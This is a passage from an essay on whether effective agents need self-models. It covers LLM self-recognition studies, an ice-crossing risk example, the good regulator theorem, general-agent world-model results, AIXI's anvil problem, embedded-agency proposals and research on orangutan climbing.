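The commenter evhub disagreed with John_Maxwell because machine learning tends to favour simple models. A predictor that also modelled itself would contain the same information twice, in the machinery that makes its predictions and in its description of that machinery. Using the same machinery for both would be simpler, and evhub thought this would amount to having an ego. John_Maxwell accepted that such a machine might predict its own outputs unusually easily, but denied that it would therefore recognize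 itself as an entity. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought the answer depended on training. If the machine's predictions changed the events its trainers scored it on, training would favour a version that took its own influence into account.

Language models provide a partial test, because they first learn to predict text they can't affect and only later learn to produce replies. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how widely models spread their next-word predictions while reading replies to the same 20 prompts. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which was trained to reply to users, spread its predictions much less widely when reading its own replies than when reading those of four other models. The base model, which lacked this training, spread its predictions about equally widely whoever had written the text.

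This fits John_Maxwell's guess about pure predictors. It supports Finnveden's explanation less, because in another model the effect appeared after training on example replies that the model hadn't written. The effect may also involve little self-recognition. G. and Lindsey traced part of it to a mechanism that makes the model more certain when the words it has just read were predictable. A model's own words are usually predictable to it, so this could happen without the model representing the text as its own.

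Models do worse when asked directly. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, asked a small chat model whether it had written various texts. In three of four datasets it could tell its own writing from a human's, but with only 57 to 66% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The base model did no better than guessing. When shown two texts together, the base model sometimes did worse than guessing, partly because it used length to tell the two authors apart but attributed the longer texts, which were its own, to the other author.

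In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models had to say which of them had written a text, and scored close to chance. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) also describes the earlier evidence as showing little consistent ability of this kind. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that when a model was asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life in 24 of 25 cases, with walks by the river and birdsong in the morning. The paper concludes that the model's "I" doesn't refer to the model and that the context supplies whatever seems likely. These tests mostly used open or older models, so newer ones may do better, but the results show that a system can learn a great deal about a type of thing without using that knowledge as information about itself.

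### Five crossings

Suppose the agent has watched animals of 6, 40 and 90 kg cross the lake, and animals of 350 and 500 kg break through. The ice can then hold at least 90 kg, but less than 350 kg. An agent that weighs 70 kg can therefore expect to get across.

If the agent picks up a 60 kg load, it will weigh 130 kg. No animal between 90 and 350 kg has tried the ice, so the agent can't tell from the crossings whether the ice would hold and has to make an assumption. For example, if it assumes the limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 90 and 350 kg, the chance that the ice breaks is (130 − 90)/(350 − 90), or about 15%.

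Engineers use a rule that relates the load to the thickness of the ice. Lorne Gold gave it in *Use of Ice Covers for Transportation* (1971):

*P* = *A* *h*²

Here *P* is the load in kilograms, *h* is the thickness of sound, floating ice in centimetres, and *A* is a constant that depends on how much risk the engineer accepts. A cautious value is 3.5. Ice 10 cm thick can then bear 350 kg, while a load of 70 kg needs about 4.5 cm and one of 130 kg about 6.1 cm. (Safety advice for people on foot is usually stricter, because the thickness of natural ice varies from place to place.)

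The agent could instead assume that all thicknesses between the two limits are equally likely. Because the load the ice can bear rises with the square of its thickness, the chance that it breaks under 130 kg is then about 21%. The crossings are the same in both cases, so the difference between 15% and 21% comes entirely from the assumption.

Someone who can drill a hole and measure the ice's thickness doesn't have to watch other animals cross it. She can use Gold's rule to estimate how much weight the ice will hold, but she still has to know her own weight.

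### How safe is safe enough?

Whether to cross also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose that walking round the lake takes 5 units of effort, falling in is as bad as spending 1,000 units, and a safe crossing takes no effort. If *p* is the chance that the ice breaks, the expected loss from crossing is 1,000*p*, which is less than 5 only if *p* is below 0.5%. The agent with the load should therefore walk round, whether its chance of falling in is 15% or 21%.

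The agent without the load needs to know how confident it can be. It can estimate this with Laplace's rule of succession. If the ice has broken in *s* of *n* similar crossings, and the agent initially considered every possible chance of breaking equally likely, the chance that the ice will break next time is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

An agent that ignores weight would count all five crossings, two of which ended in the water, and estimate its chance of falling in at 3/7, or 43%. An agent that knows it weighs less than 90 kg can count only the three animals under that weight. None of them fell in, so the estimate drops to 1/5, or 20%, which is still 40 times too high. The agent would have to see about 200 crossings without an accident to bring the estimate below 0.5%.

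But the rule of succession treats the crossings as interchangeable, so it doesn't take the animals' weights into account. The agent may well know that if ice holds a heavier animal, it should hold a lighter one in the same place. On this assumption, the 90 kg animal's crossing is enough to show that the ice will hold 70 kg, and the crossings of the 6 and 40 kg animals add no further evidence.

The remaining risk is that the assumption is wrong in this case. Let *q* be the chance of that, and suppose the agent would then fall back on its earlier estimate of 20%. Its overall risk is 0.2*q*, which is below 0.5% if *q* is below 2.5%. So an agent that is more than 97.5% sure that the comparison with the heavier animal holds can cross after one relevant observation instead of about 200. It might have learned the principle from branches, planks or mud, without ever being near ice.

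### Trying it instead

The obvious alternative is to step onto the ice and see. Ismael and Pollock think agents generally learn what they can do this way: an agent judges that she will be able to do something because she has often done it in similar circumstances. She must be able to tell what she did deliberately from what merely happened to her, but she doesn't need to know which of her properties made the action succeed.

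An advantage of a trial is that its result depends on the agent's actual weight, load, foot shape and how heavily it treads, so the result is correct for that crossing even if the agent has misjudged any of these.

Trials are also the better choice when failure does little harm. If the lake were a shallow pond, and the penalty for falling in were 10 instead of 1,000, crossing would be worthwhile whenever the chance of breaking was below 50%, so the estimate of 20% from three safe crossings would be good enough. If the ice did break, the agent would get wet and have a better estimate for next time.

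An agent can't use what it learns from a fatal fall. Its record of its own crossings is also misleading, because it can't include a fatal one. Suppose each crossing carries a 10% risk of death. About 35% of animals would survive ten crossings (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and all of them would remember ten successes and no failures. By the rule of succession, each would estimate the risk of the next crossing at 1/12, or about 8%. After 200 crossings, a survivor would estimate it at about 0.5%, though the risk would still be 10%.

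An animal that watches others can see the failures as well as the successes. This is why prediction from others' experience matters most when a failed trial would kill. But only an agent that knows how it compares with the others can apply what it saw to itself. (The same difficulty arises for AIXI, an idealized agent that learns from its own actions and rewards.)

### What can go wrong

The agent may be wrong about its weight. If it believes it weighs 70 kg, it is still within the safe range as long as it really weighs no more than 90 kg. A growing animal can use up this margin in a season if it doesn't update its estimate. An agent that overestimates its weight loses 5 by taking a detour, while one that underestimates it may lose 1,000. An agent that is unsure therefore does better to assume that its weight is at the heavy end of the plausible range.

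It may also compare itself with the wrong animals. A reference class is the group of cases used to predict a new case. Suppose all the animals that crossed were brown and all those that fell in were white, because the brown species is smaller. An unusually large brown animal might recognize itself correctly, group itself with the other brown animals, and walk out, wrongly concluding that the ice will hold it. The small animals may also have crossed near the shore, which is weak evidence about ice over a current in the middle.

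The load an animal puts on the ice depends on its feet as well as its weight. A 90 kg animal standing on four broad paws of 100 cm² each puts 0.225 kg on every square centimetre. A 70 kg animal on four hooves of 35 cm² each puts 0.5 kg on the same area, more than twice as much. This may not matter on a solid sheet, which bends over a wide area and responds mainly to the total load, but it matters more on a thin crust that can give way under one foot. The principle that ice which held a heavier animal will hold a lighter one is therefore safest when the two have similar feet and move in a similar way.

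Finally, the ice may have changed. By Gold's rule, ice that loses a fifth of its thickness can hold only 64% as much weight, because 0.8² is 0.64. If the ice could just hold the 90 kg animal in the morning, after that loss it would hold only about 58 kg by the afternoon, and the 70 kg agent would fall in. The earlier crossings may also have cracked the ice. In this case the agent's self-model is accurate, but its model of the lake is wrong.

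### Getting by without a self-model

An animal could avoid most of these mistakes by testing the ice with one foot. It doesn't need to estimate its own weight, because its body supplies the weight. It also learns the state of the ice now rather than this morning. If it leans harder and harder until most of its weight is on the ice, it learns nearly as much as it would from stepping out, and can pull back if it hears a crack. The animal learns much less from a light tap. If it weighs 70 kg and presses with 20 kg, it learns only that the ice will hold 20 kg. The test also covers only the ice at the edge, so the animal would have to repeat it all the way across. An agent that can predict can combine the two methods, using the crossings to decide whether the lake is worth trying and its foot to check whether the ice has changed.

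Copying works well if the animal follows one that resembles it. It might have an instinct to follow its own kind, and if adults of that kind all weigh about the same, this will usually lead it onto ice that can hold it. The animal doesn't need to represent its own weight. The instinct fails when the animal differs from its companions in a way the instinct doesn't account for. If it is carrying 60 kg and follows an unladen companion, it may fall through ice that held the companion. An animal that chose its leader by comparing sizes, and refused to follow when it was carrying something heavy, would need at least a small self-model.

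A species can also inherit caution. If ancestors that walked onto ice tended to drown, their surviving relatives may have passed on a fear of it, so their descendants can avoid ice without testing it or working out whether it would hold them. This instinct is brittle in the same way as Ismael and Pollock's built-in description. It suits the typical member of the species in the conditions its ancestors met, so even a young animal light enough to cross the ice will go around it.

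An animal's fear of ice may be worth the unnecessary detours it causes. Suppose an animal comes to a frozen lake 100 times in its life, and the ice would have held it 40 of those times. If each detour takes 5 units, the animal wastes 200 units over its lifetime by going around when it could have crossed. An animal with a self-model could save those units by crossing whenever the ice was safe, but one fatal misjudgement in every five lifetimes would cancel the gain.

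## Must an effective agent model itself?

The best-known theorems on this question show at most that an agent that is good at a wide range of tasks must contain information about its environment, not that it must model itself. The oldest shows less than that. AIXI, an idealized planner that researchers have treated as a gold standard for general intelligence, has no model of itself, but it does poorly when its actions can damage the computer it runs on.

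### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady, such as a thermostat or an air traffic controller. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed to prove that regulating a system well requires making a model of it.

In their setup, the system is in some state *s*, and each state has a fixed probability. The regulator responds with an action *r*, and the two together determine the outcome *z*. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible:

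*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*)

Entropy measures how much the outcome varies, and is zero if the outcome is always the same. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulators choose their action as a function of the system's state, *r* = *h*(*s*).

Suppose a room is cold half the time and hot half the time, and a regulator can switch on a gas heater, an electric heater or a fan. Either heater makes the cold room comfortable and the hot room stifling. The fan makes the hot room comfortable and the cold room freezing. If the regulator always chooses correctly, the room is always comfortable and the entropy of the outcome is zero. If it chooses wrongly 10% of the time in both hot and cold rooms, the room is comfortable 90% of the time, stifling 5% and freezing 5%, and the entropy is about 0.57 bits.

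A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between two heaters is also optimal, because both heaters have the same result, but Conant and Ashby count it as unnecessarily complex. Without the coin, the regulator follows a table with two rows, such as one that lists the gas heater for a cold room and the fan for a hot room. This table is the function *h*, and it is all the theorem means by a model of the room.

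To prove this, suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes took an action that led to one outcome and sometimes an action that led to another. Taking the action with the more common outcome slightly more often would make the outcomes more uneven and lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore have the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them.

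You can't use the table to answer questions such as what would happen if the fan ran in a cold room, so by Minsky's definition it is hardly a model of the room. Yet Conant and Ashby concluded that a living brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently.

They also described how a cow keeps its blood at a steady temperature. When ice-cold air blows past the cow, its brain raises heat production as soon as the skin senses the cold, before the blood has cooled. Here the regulated system includes the cow's own body. But the theorem requires only a reliable response to each state of that system, so it doesn't show that the cow represents itself.

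### Criticisms and repairs

According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), Conant and Ashby's paper has over 1,700 citations, though people dispute whether it proves what its title claims. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) called the paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. A regulator that copied the system's state as its output would count as a model of the system. The proof also treats the regulator as always able to observe that state perfectly.

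The function can be even emptier than a copy. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, pointed out, it could assign the same action to every state. Suppose it is so cold outside that opening the window makes the room freezing, whatever its temperature was before. A regulator that always opens the window then has an entropy of zero, so it is optimal, and a table with the same entry in both rows counts as a model. The people in the room might not call this good regulation. (Conant and Ashby set aside cases where optimal regulators produce different outcomes, on the grounds that these would only complicate the proof.)

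Wentworth repaired the theorem in stages. He first gave the regulator an input *x*, such as a thermometer reading, instead of the state itself. If *x* is enough to work out the state, the simplest optimal regulator acts as if it had worked out the state and then ignored *x*. If *x* is only partial evidence, and the regulator maximizes expected utility instead of minimizing entropy, it acts as if it had worked out the probability of each state given *x*, or *P*(*s* | *x*). The regulator need not actually do either calculation, since one that set the heater directly from the thermometer reading could behave identically.

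His main result gives conditions under which an optimal regulator must store a model. Information must arrive in at least two stages, and the regulator must keep a summary of the first stage until it acts. There must be a penalty for storing information, so that the summary contains no more than it needs to. The later information must be able to change the task in enough ways that any difference in *P*(*s* | *x*) would matter for at least one version of the task. The summary then has to contain exactly the probabilities *P*(*s* | *x*), in some encoding.

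Suppose an animal looks at the ice in the morning and decides in the afternoon whether to cross. Depending on what it saw, the chance that the ice will hold is 60%, 90% or 95%. If crossing is always worthwhile when the chance is above 80%, the animal only has to remember "cross" or "don't cross". But if the food on the far side varies, so that crossing is worthwhile above 80% on some afternoons and only above 92% on others, the animal has to remember which of the three chances applies.

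The system's state can include facts about the agent, although this result doesn't single the agent out. Suppose the animal's weight changes from day to day and the animal can gauge it only in the morning. If it may face branches and steep slopes as well as ice in the afternoon, its summary has to include information about its weight. If its weight never changed, evolution could build in the right responses and the summary could leave weight out, just as Perry's Z-landers leave out Z-land.

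*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends the original result in another direction, to outcomes that depend partly on chance. The extended result applies more widely, but it is no more about the agent than the original was.

Control engineers have a related result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. Suppose a car's cruise control has to hold exactly 100 km/h on a hill whose slope is constant but unknown. If it adds throttle only in proportion to the speed error, it will fail, because at zero error it would add nothing and the car would slow down. It needs a component that adds up past errors and holds its total when the error is zero, so that its constant output balances the constant pull of the hill. Roughly, a controller that removes such errors completely, even if the car's properties change slightly, must contain something that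 can generate the same kind of signal as the disturbance. The "internal model" is therefore a model of the hill's pull, not of the controller. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that both this principle and the good regulator theorem define an internal model so loosely that even systems that don't use one qualify.

### What a general agent must know

Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals. They assume an environment with a finite number of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. They also assume that for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

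Let *P* be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. An observer who sees only how the agent acts when given different goals can calculate an estimate of *P* whose error is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

Suppose a robot slips on a certain icy step 30% of the time. If *n* is 101 and *δ* is 0.1, the observer can estimate this probability to within about 0.07. If *n* is 10,001, the error is at most about 0.007.

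The observer finds the probability by offering the robot something like a series of bets. In each one, the robot chooses whether to aim for at most *k* slips in 50 attempts at the step or for more than *k*, and its first move must show its choice. If *k* is 5, a competent robot will aim for more than 5 slips, and if *k* is 25, it will aim for at most 25. It will switch when *k* is around 15, which is 30% of 50.

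Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The recovered models were still fairly accurate, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

This challenges Brooks's view that a robot can do without a model. His robot Herbert had only a few fixed things to do, so it isn't a counterexample. The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal for every goal of this kind without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

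The theorem's model is of the environment, but its probabilities describe what follows from the agent's own actions, so they reflect some of the agent's capacities, such as how reliably it can climb the icy step. The agent could have all this information without any entry for itself, just as Beckermann's agent can store where an apple is without one. It might then be unable to work out how often it would slip if it were heavier. The theorem also shows only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

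Richens and colleagues suggest that a risk of death could force an animal to learn a world model, because it would have to succeed without repeated attempts. However, their proof assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, and a dead animal can't return to any earlier state. The theorem therefore doesn't cover cases where the animal could die, such as by drowning in a frozen lake.

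*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't fully observe their surroundings. The result requires the agent to achieve more than half the best possible success rate, because an agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin could reach half without revealing anything. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals concern the actual states. The agent has to know the odds to pick the better bet, although it may never find out whether it won. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

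### Beliefs for a thermostat

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues proved a theorem that covers even very simple devices. They start with a set of acceptable joint states of the agent and its environment. The agent is a good regulator if some of these states form a group that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief about the environment.

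For example, suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. A thermostat turns the heater off when the room reaches 22 °C and on when it falls to 19 °C. In whole degrees, the thermostat is in its "on" state only from 19 to 21 °C, and in its "off" state only from 20 to 22 °C. An observer can interpret each state as the belief that the room is within the corresponding range. The thermostat updates its state with each new reading so that this belief stays true.

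The observer decides what counts as the agent, which states are acceptable and how to interpret what the agent does. By the same theorem, even a doorstop has a model, because an observer can interpret its only internal state as an unchanging belief that the door is where it should be. Virgo and colleagues accept this but call the model trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change in complicated ways as she finds clues and questions witnesses.

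The theorem also applies to agents that regulate themselves, such as an animal that keeps its own temperature steady. Even then, the model is of the environment, and the observer, rather than the agent, uses it.

### AIXI, a planner outside its world

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as an idealized agent that maximizes reward in an unknown environment. No real computer could run it, because it considers every program that might be producing what it perceives. At each step AIXI takes an action *a* and receives a percept *e*, which includes a reward *r*. It keeps the programs that would have produced all its percepts so far and gives each one a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), where *ℓ* is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. The weighted programs give *ξ*(*e* | *h*, *a*), the probability of percept *e* if AIXI takes action *a* after the history *h*.

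AIXI then takes the action with the highest value *Q*, where

*Q*(*h*, *a*) = Σₑ *ξ*(*e* | *h*, *a*) [*r* + *V*(*hae*)]

*V*(*h*) = maxₐ *Q*(*h*, *a*)

The value of an action is the reward it brings plus the value of the situation it leads to, averaged over everything AIXI might perceive next. The value of a situation is the value of the best action available in it. At the end of AIXI's planned lifetime, *V* is zero.

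AIXI leaves itself out of its models of the world. Those models are programs that take AIXI's actions as inputs, and nothing in them determines how it chooses those actions. None of them could contain AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than any of them. When AIXI calculates how much future reward to expect, it assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step, whatever has happened by then. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) repeats a common comparison between AIXI and someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think that the game is simulating him.

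### The anvil problem

Suppose (impossibly) that AIXI runs on a computer with an anvil hanging over it from a rope, and controls a robot arm that can cut the rope. AIXI has 100 steps left and normally receives a reward of 0.1 per step, so it will receive a total of 10 if it leaves the rope alone. Cutting the rope releases a reward of 1 but also drops the anvil on the computer, so AIXI would receive a total of only 1.

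Two programs both fit everything AIXI has perceived so far. In the first, AIXI cuts the rope, gets the prize and carries on as usual, for a total reward of 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. In the second, AIXI gets the prize, but everything then goes blank and the rewards stop, for a total of 1. If *q* is the second program's share of the weight, AIXI will cut the rope when 10.9(1 − *q*) + *q* is more than 10, or when *q* is below about 9%. The second program needs an extra instruction to make everything go blank. If that instruction takes 10 bits, the program has 1/1,024 of the first's weight, so *q* is about 0.1% and AIXI cuts the rope, dropping the anvil on itself.

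AIXI can represent a future in which its percepts go blank and its rewards stop, but not one in which it stops choosing. Even in the blank future, its decision rule has it keep picking the best available action, though all of them are useless. So the anvil problem, often described as AIXI's inability to represent its own destruction, is only partly captured by that description.

Simulating the physics of the whole room, including the computer, may not solve this, because the program would also have to specify where in the room AIXI's percepts come from. If the program took them from a camera on the wall, AIXI would expect to see the anvil flatten its computer and then to keep moving the arm, whereas if it took them from a socket in the computer, AIXI would expect darkness. Both programs may fit the evidence equally well before the anvil falls.

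### Could AIXI learn to be careful?

Learning from pain would protect AIXI only partly. Its designers might fit a sensor that subtracts 5 from its reward whenever something hits the computer hard. After a few knocks, AIXI would expect only 10.9 − 5 = 5.9 from cutting the rope, and would leave it alone. But it would have learned only how much reward a knock takes away, not what the anvil would do. If the prize were worth 7, AIXI would expect 7 + 9.9 − 5 = 11.9 and cut the rope. Pain also protects it only from the kinds of harm its designers thought of, and pulling out the plug might not set off the sensor.

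AIXI would learn more from near misses. Suppose a falling brick destroys one of its two cameras. The remaining programs have to account for the loss of half its view, and a general rule that crushed parts stop sending signals is a short way to do this. The rule also covers the socket in the computer, so *q* may rise well above 9%. AIXI might learn the same rule by watching anvils crush other computers, as long as its programs trace its own percepts to a computer of that kind. This reasoning is close to the ice argument. AIXI could apply the rule with a model of where its percepts come from, which is a small part of a self-model, even without a model of how it makes decisions.

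Near misses don't help AIXI learn about damage to its decision-making. Suppose a blow makes the computer choose bad actions for a day. These actions would appear in AIXI's history, but AIXI doesn't predict its own actions, so it would learn nothing from them about how it is likely to choose after the next blow. It would still assume that all its future choices will be perfect.

A more technical defence starts from the fact that AIXI's probabilities needn't add up to one, because some programs stop producing percepts. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying. Death is then equivalent to receiving zero reward forever, so AIXI will tend to avoid it if its other rewards are positive and seek it if they are negative. AIXI therefore does have something like an expectation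 of death. But the paper also proves that AIXI becomes more confident over time that it will survive. An animal that judges the ice only from its own crossings has the same difficulty, because it has survived all of them.

### Putting the agent back into the world

Ordinary programs can make AIXI's mistake on a smaller scale. *World-models containing self-models*, a forum post by Daniel, describes a system that learns to predict the next state of the world from the current state and its own action. It plans by searching through sequences of actions. One action gives a fairly large reward but forces the system to do nothing for the rest of the episode.

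Suppose an episode has ten steps, ordinary actions earn 1 each, and the tempting action earns 3. The system learns that doing nothing earns nothing. But its planner assumes it will always be free to choose, so it expects 3 + 9 = 12 from the tempting action but gets only 3. It could make this mistake in every episode, because experience never changes the assumption.

Daniel solves this by training a second predictor, which predicts the next state from the current one without being told the action. To predict well, it has to learn what the system will do, including when it will do nothing. The planner can then use this predictor for every step after the first. Bill Hibbard proposed a similar idea in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014). His agent looks back over its history, calculates how much value followed each of its actions, and learns to predict that value directly.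 It doesn't have to assume that its present decision rule will make its later choices, so it can account for changes in its own computing power.

A commenter named Jessica objected that Daniel's second predictor would learn how the system behaves without being able to reason about the program behind that behavior. She also pointed out that an agent may not have time to run an exact model of itself. If an agent tests every hypothesis up to 20 bits long for one second each, it runs for about a million seconds, or 12 days. A hypothesis that described the agent exactly would have to predict the result of those 12 days of computing in one second. Daniel agreed that this was a problem. A rougher self-model may be enough, but the agent then needs some way to reason about computations that it can't run in full.

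Reflective oracles avoid this problem in theory. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do. A program could ask the oracle whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A reflective oracle can answer such a question at random. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so neither answer is wrong. Researchers used these oracles to define a version of AIXI whose hypotheses can include agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, but it still assumes unlimited computing power. They also describe Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own future choices as well as its environment, and a proposal by Orseau and Ring in which the agent is part of the data in the universe's computation. They doubt that the most extreme version of that proposal is a useful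 theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct way to put AIXI into its world, which is to have it predict its actions and percepts as one sequence. They call the result joint AIXI and prove that it can fail to learn even an environment that just repeats each of its actions back to it. The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself. Joint AIXI does learn to predict any deterministic environment if it rescales its probabilities to add up to one.

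*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for agents that interact. To predict another agent, an agent may need to know what the other expects it to do. Beckermann's AL first needed a symbol for itself in a similar situation. In the paper's framework, each hypothesis is a whole "universe" that contains the agent as well as its surroundings, so the agent has to learn about itself in the same way it learns about everything else. Its predictions converge on the truth if the true universe is among its hypotheses, and Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to ensure that the true universe is included.

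Such an agent can also use itself as evidence about others. Suppose it plays a game against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. An agent that expects its copy to choose as it does will cooperate, and will end up with more than an agent that betrays its copy because it treats their choices as independent.

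These agents could represent the part of the anvil problem that AIXI can't, because they consider some universes in which the anvil falls and the agent's choices stop or turn to nonsense. But before the anvil falls, they would still need a reason to think they live in one of those universes, such as having seen what anvils do to other computers.

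## Do animals predict what their bodies can do?

Many animals judge a branch or a gap before they commit to it, and some take their own size into account. No one has proved mathematically that they need a self-model to do this, so the evidence has to come from observing and testing them. The best evidence comes from fruit flies, but the idea that started much of the research was about apes.

### The clambering hypothesis

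Povinelli and Cant (1995), in *Arboreal Clambering and the Evolution of Self-Conception*, proposed that the ability to think of oneself arose in the common ancestor of great apes and humans because that ancestor was a heavy animal living in trees with fragile branches. Their argument about branches is the closest in biology to the ice argument.

Daniel Povinelli studied the minds of chimpanzees, and John Cant studied how primates move. According to Wright's magazine article *The Tarzan Syndrome*, which is based on interviews with both men, they arrived at the idea while following orangutans through the forests of Sumatra. Cant called the orangutan's slow way of getting from tree to tree "clambering". The animal holds several supports at once, shifts its weight between them, and often stops partway and tries something else.

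Their argument starts from the size of the ancestor, which probably lived in trees and weighed at least three times as much as the heaviest tree-dwelling monkey. Branches that would carry a monkey bend or snap under an animal that heavy, and a fall of ten metres could kill it. A monkey can manage with a small set of repeated movements, but these often wouldn't have worked for the ancestor. An ape that understood that its own body was bending the branch could plan where to put its weight, so over millions of years such apes would have survived more often. Once an ape could think of its body as a cause, it had a concept of itself that could expand to cover other things.

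Size matters so much because the same branch sinks further under a heavier animal. The compliance of a branch is the distance it moves for a given force. If a branch sinks 1 mm for every newton, it will sink about 5 cm under a 5 kg monkey and nearly 80 cm under an 80 kg male orangutan, unless it breaks first.

Povinelli told Wright that a monkey just jumps onto the end of a branch and holds on when it bends. Its falls are rare and do little harm. If he is right, a monkey can leave its own weight out of its model of the trees for much the same reason that Perry's Z-landers leave out Z-land.

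The weakest step is the claim that the risk of falling led apes to evolve self-conception. Evolution could instead have favoured apes that tested each branch by hand or preferred thick ones. Unlike the animal at the lake, which learns from other animals, the ape in this story also learns mostly from its own slips, and it can remember which branches gave way without knowing its own weight.

Povinelli distinguished apes from monkeys mainly because chimpanzees and orangutans recognize themselves in mirrors and monkeys don't. He thought social life explained this poorly, since monkeys have complicated social lives and orangutans live mostly alone. On his account, orangutans should still represent their own bodies because they still clamber, and chimpanzees and gorillas should have inherited the ability from a clambering ancestor.

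Gorillas are a problem for the hypothesis. *Self-recognition in chimpanzees and orangutans, but not gorillas* reports that gorillas failed the mirror test, even though the same study included a check that they were interested in such marks and willing to touch them. *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)* (Vanhooland, Mager and colleagues, 2025) recounts Povinelli's suggestion that gorillas lost the ability when the timing of their development changed. Gordon Gallup, who devised the mirror test, thinks chimpanzees may be losing it too. Either could be right, but if any descendant of the clambering ancestor may have lost the ability, one species' failure is hardly evidence against the hypothesis.

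The primatologist Frans de Waal told Wright that some spider monkeys climb in ways as complex as anything orangutans do. Povinelli replied that nobody else had explained why mirror recognition was restricted to apes and humans, though he added that this didn't make his explanation right. The restriction has since become doubtful. *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (de Waal, 2019) lists dolphins, Asian elephants and magpies among the animals that have passed the mirror test. Magpies don't risk breaking branches with their weight, so heavy climbing can't be the only route to whatever the test measures.

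De Waal also argues that a monkey needs to know whether a branch can carry its weight before landing on it. He presents this as an obvious fact of monkey life, not as an experimental result. Povinelli denied this very claim.

### Apes among flexible branches

An orangutan could avoid much calculation if it could see how far a branch would bend. Van Casteren, Sellers and colleagues (2013), in *Factors Affecting the Compliance and Sway Properties of Tree Branches*, tested whether it could. In Sumatran trees that orangutans use, they hung ropes over 30 branches and pulled down with a force gauge at 123 points. The branch's thickness at each point accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in compliance, which is how far a branch bends under a given force. Adding the distance to the tip improved this by less than two percentage points, and the stiffness of the wood alone explained less than 6%.

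An ape can usually judge roughly by thickness which branches will sink more, but how far each one sinks also depends on the ape's weight. An adult whose weight hardly changes could get by with a rule learned from experience, such as "don't hang from anything thinner than my wrist", using its wrist only as a convenient measure.

An orangutan has to keep changing the rule as it grows. Adult males in Borneo can weigh up to 90 kg, roughly ten times as much as an infant that is starting to climb without its mother. Chappell, Phillips and colleagues (2015), in *The Ontogeny of Gap Crossing Behaviour in Bornean Orangutans*, followed 12 wild orangutans, from a one-year-old to fully grown adults, and recorded 8,652 crossings between trees. They measured each animal's forearm from photographs, using three parallel laser beams 4 cm apart for scale.

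The orangutans crossed between trees by pulling thin branches from the next tree towards themselves, riding a support as it bent under them, or rocking a support back and forth until the next tree came within reach. The one-year-old made about nine independent crossings a day and the three-year-old about 61. Rocking was uncommon at every age but peaked at four and five, well before the animals were heavy enough to benefit most from it. Chappell and colleagues attributed this early peak to play. Riding became more common with age. The three-year-old set off from a tree trunk in about 16% of its crossings, and the adult males in about 85%. Trunks are usually thicker than branches and take more force to bend, so they suit a heavy animal.

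Small orangutans were also bolder for their size. Those with forearms shorter than 35 cm sometimes crossed gaps 15 to 22 times as long as their forearms, while those with forearms longer than 40 cm never crossed gaps more than 12 times as long.

An orangutan rocking a tree to cross a gap often starts by pushing away from where it wants to go, which looks like planning. Chappell and colleagues cite an earlier proposal that it must form a mental picture of the crossing first. It may do so, but it could also learn by feeling when a push helps, as a child on a swing learns to lean backwards to go forwards. The technique is worth learning because rocking across uses less than half the energy of jumping and about a tenth of what it would take to climb down, walk and climb up again.

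These changes with age fit a self-model that includes weight and is updated as the animal grows, but they fit practice alone just as well. The four-year-old made about 81 crossings a day, or nearly 30,000 a year at that rate, which is enough practice for any orangutan to keep adjusting as it grows.

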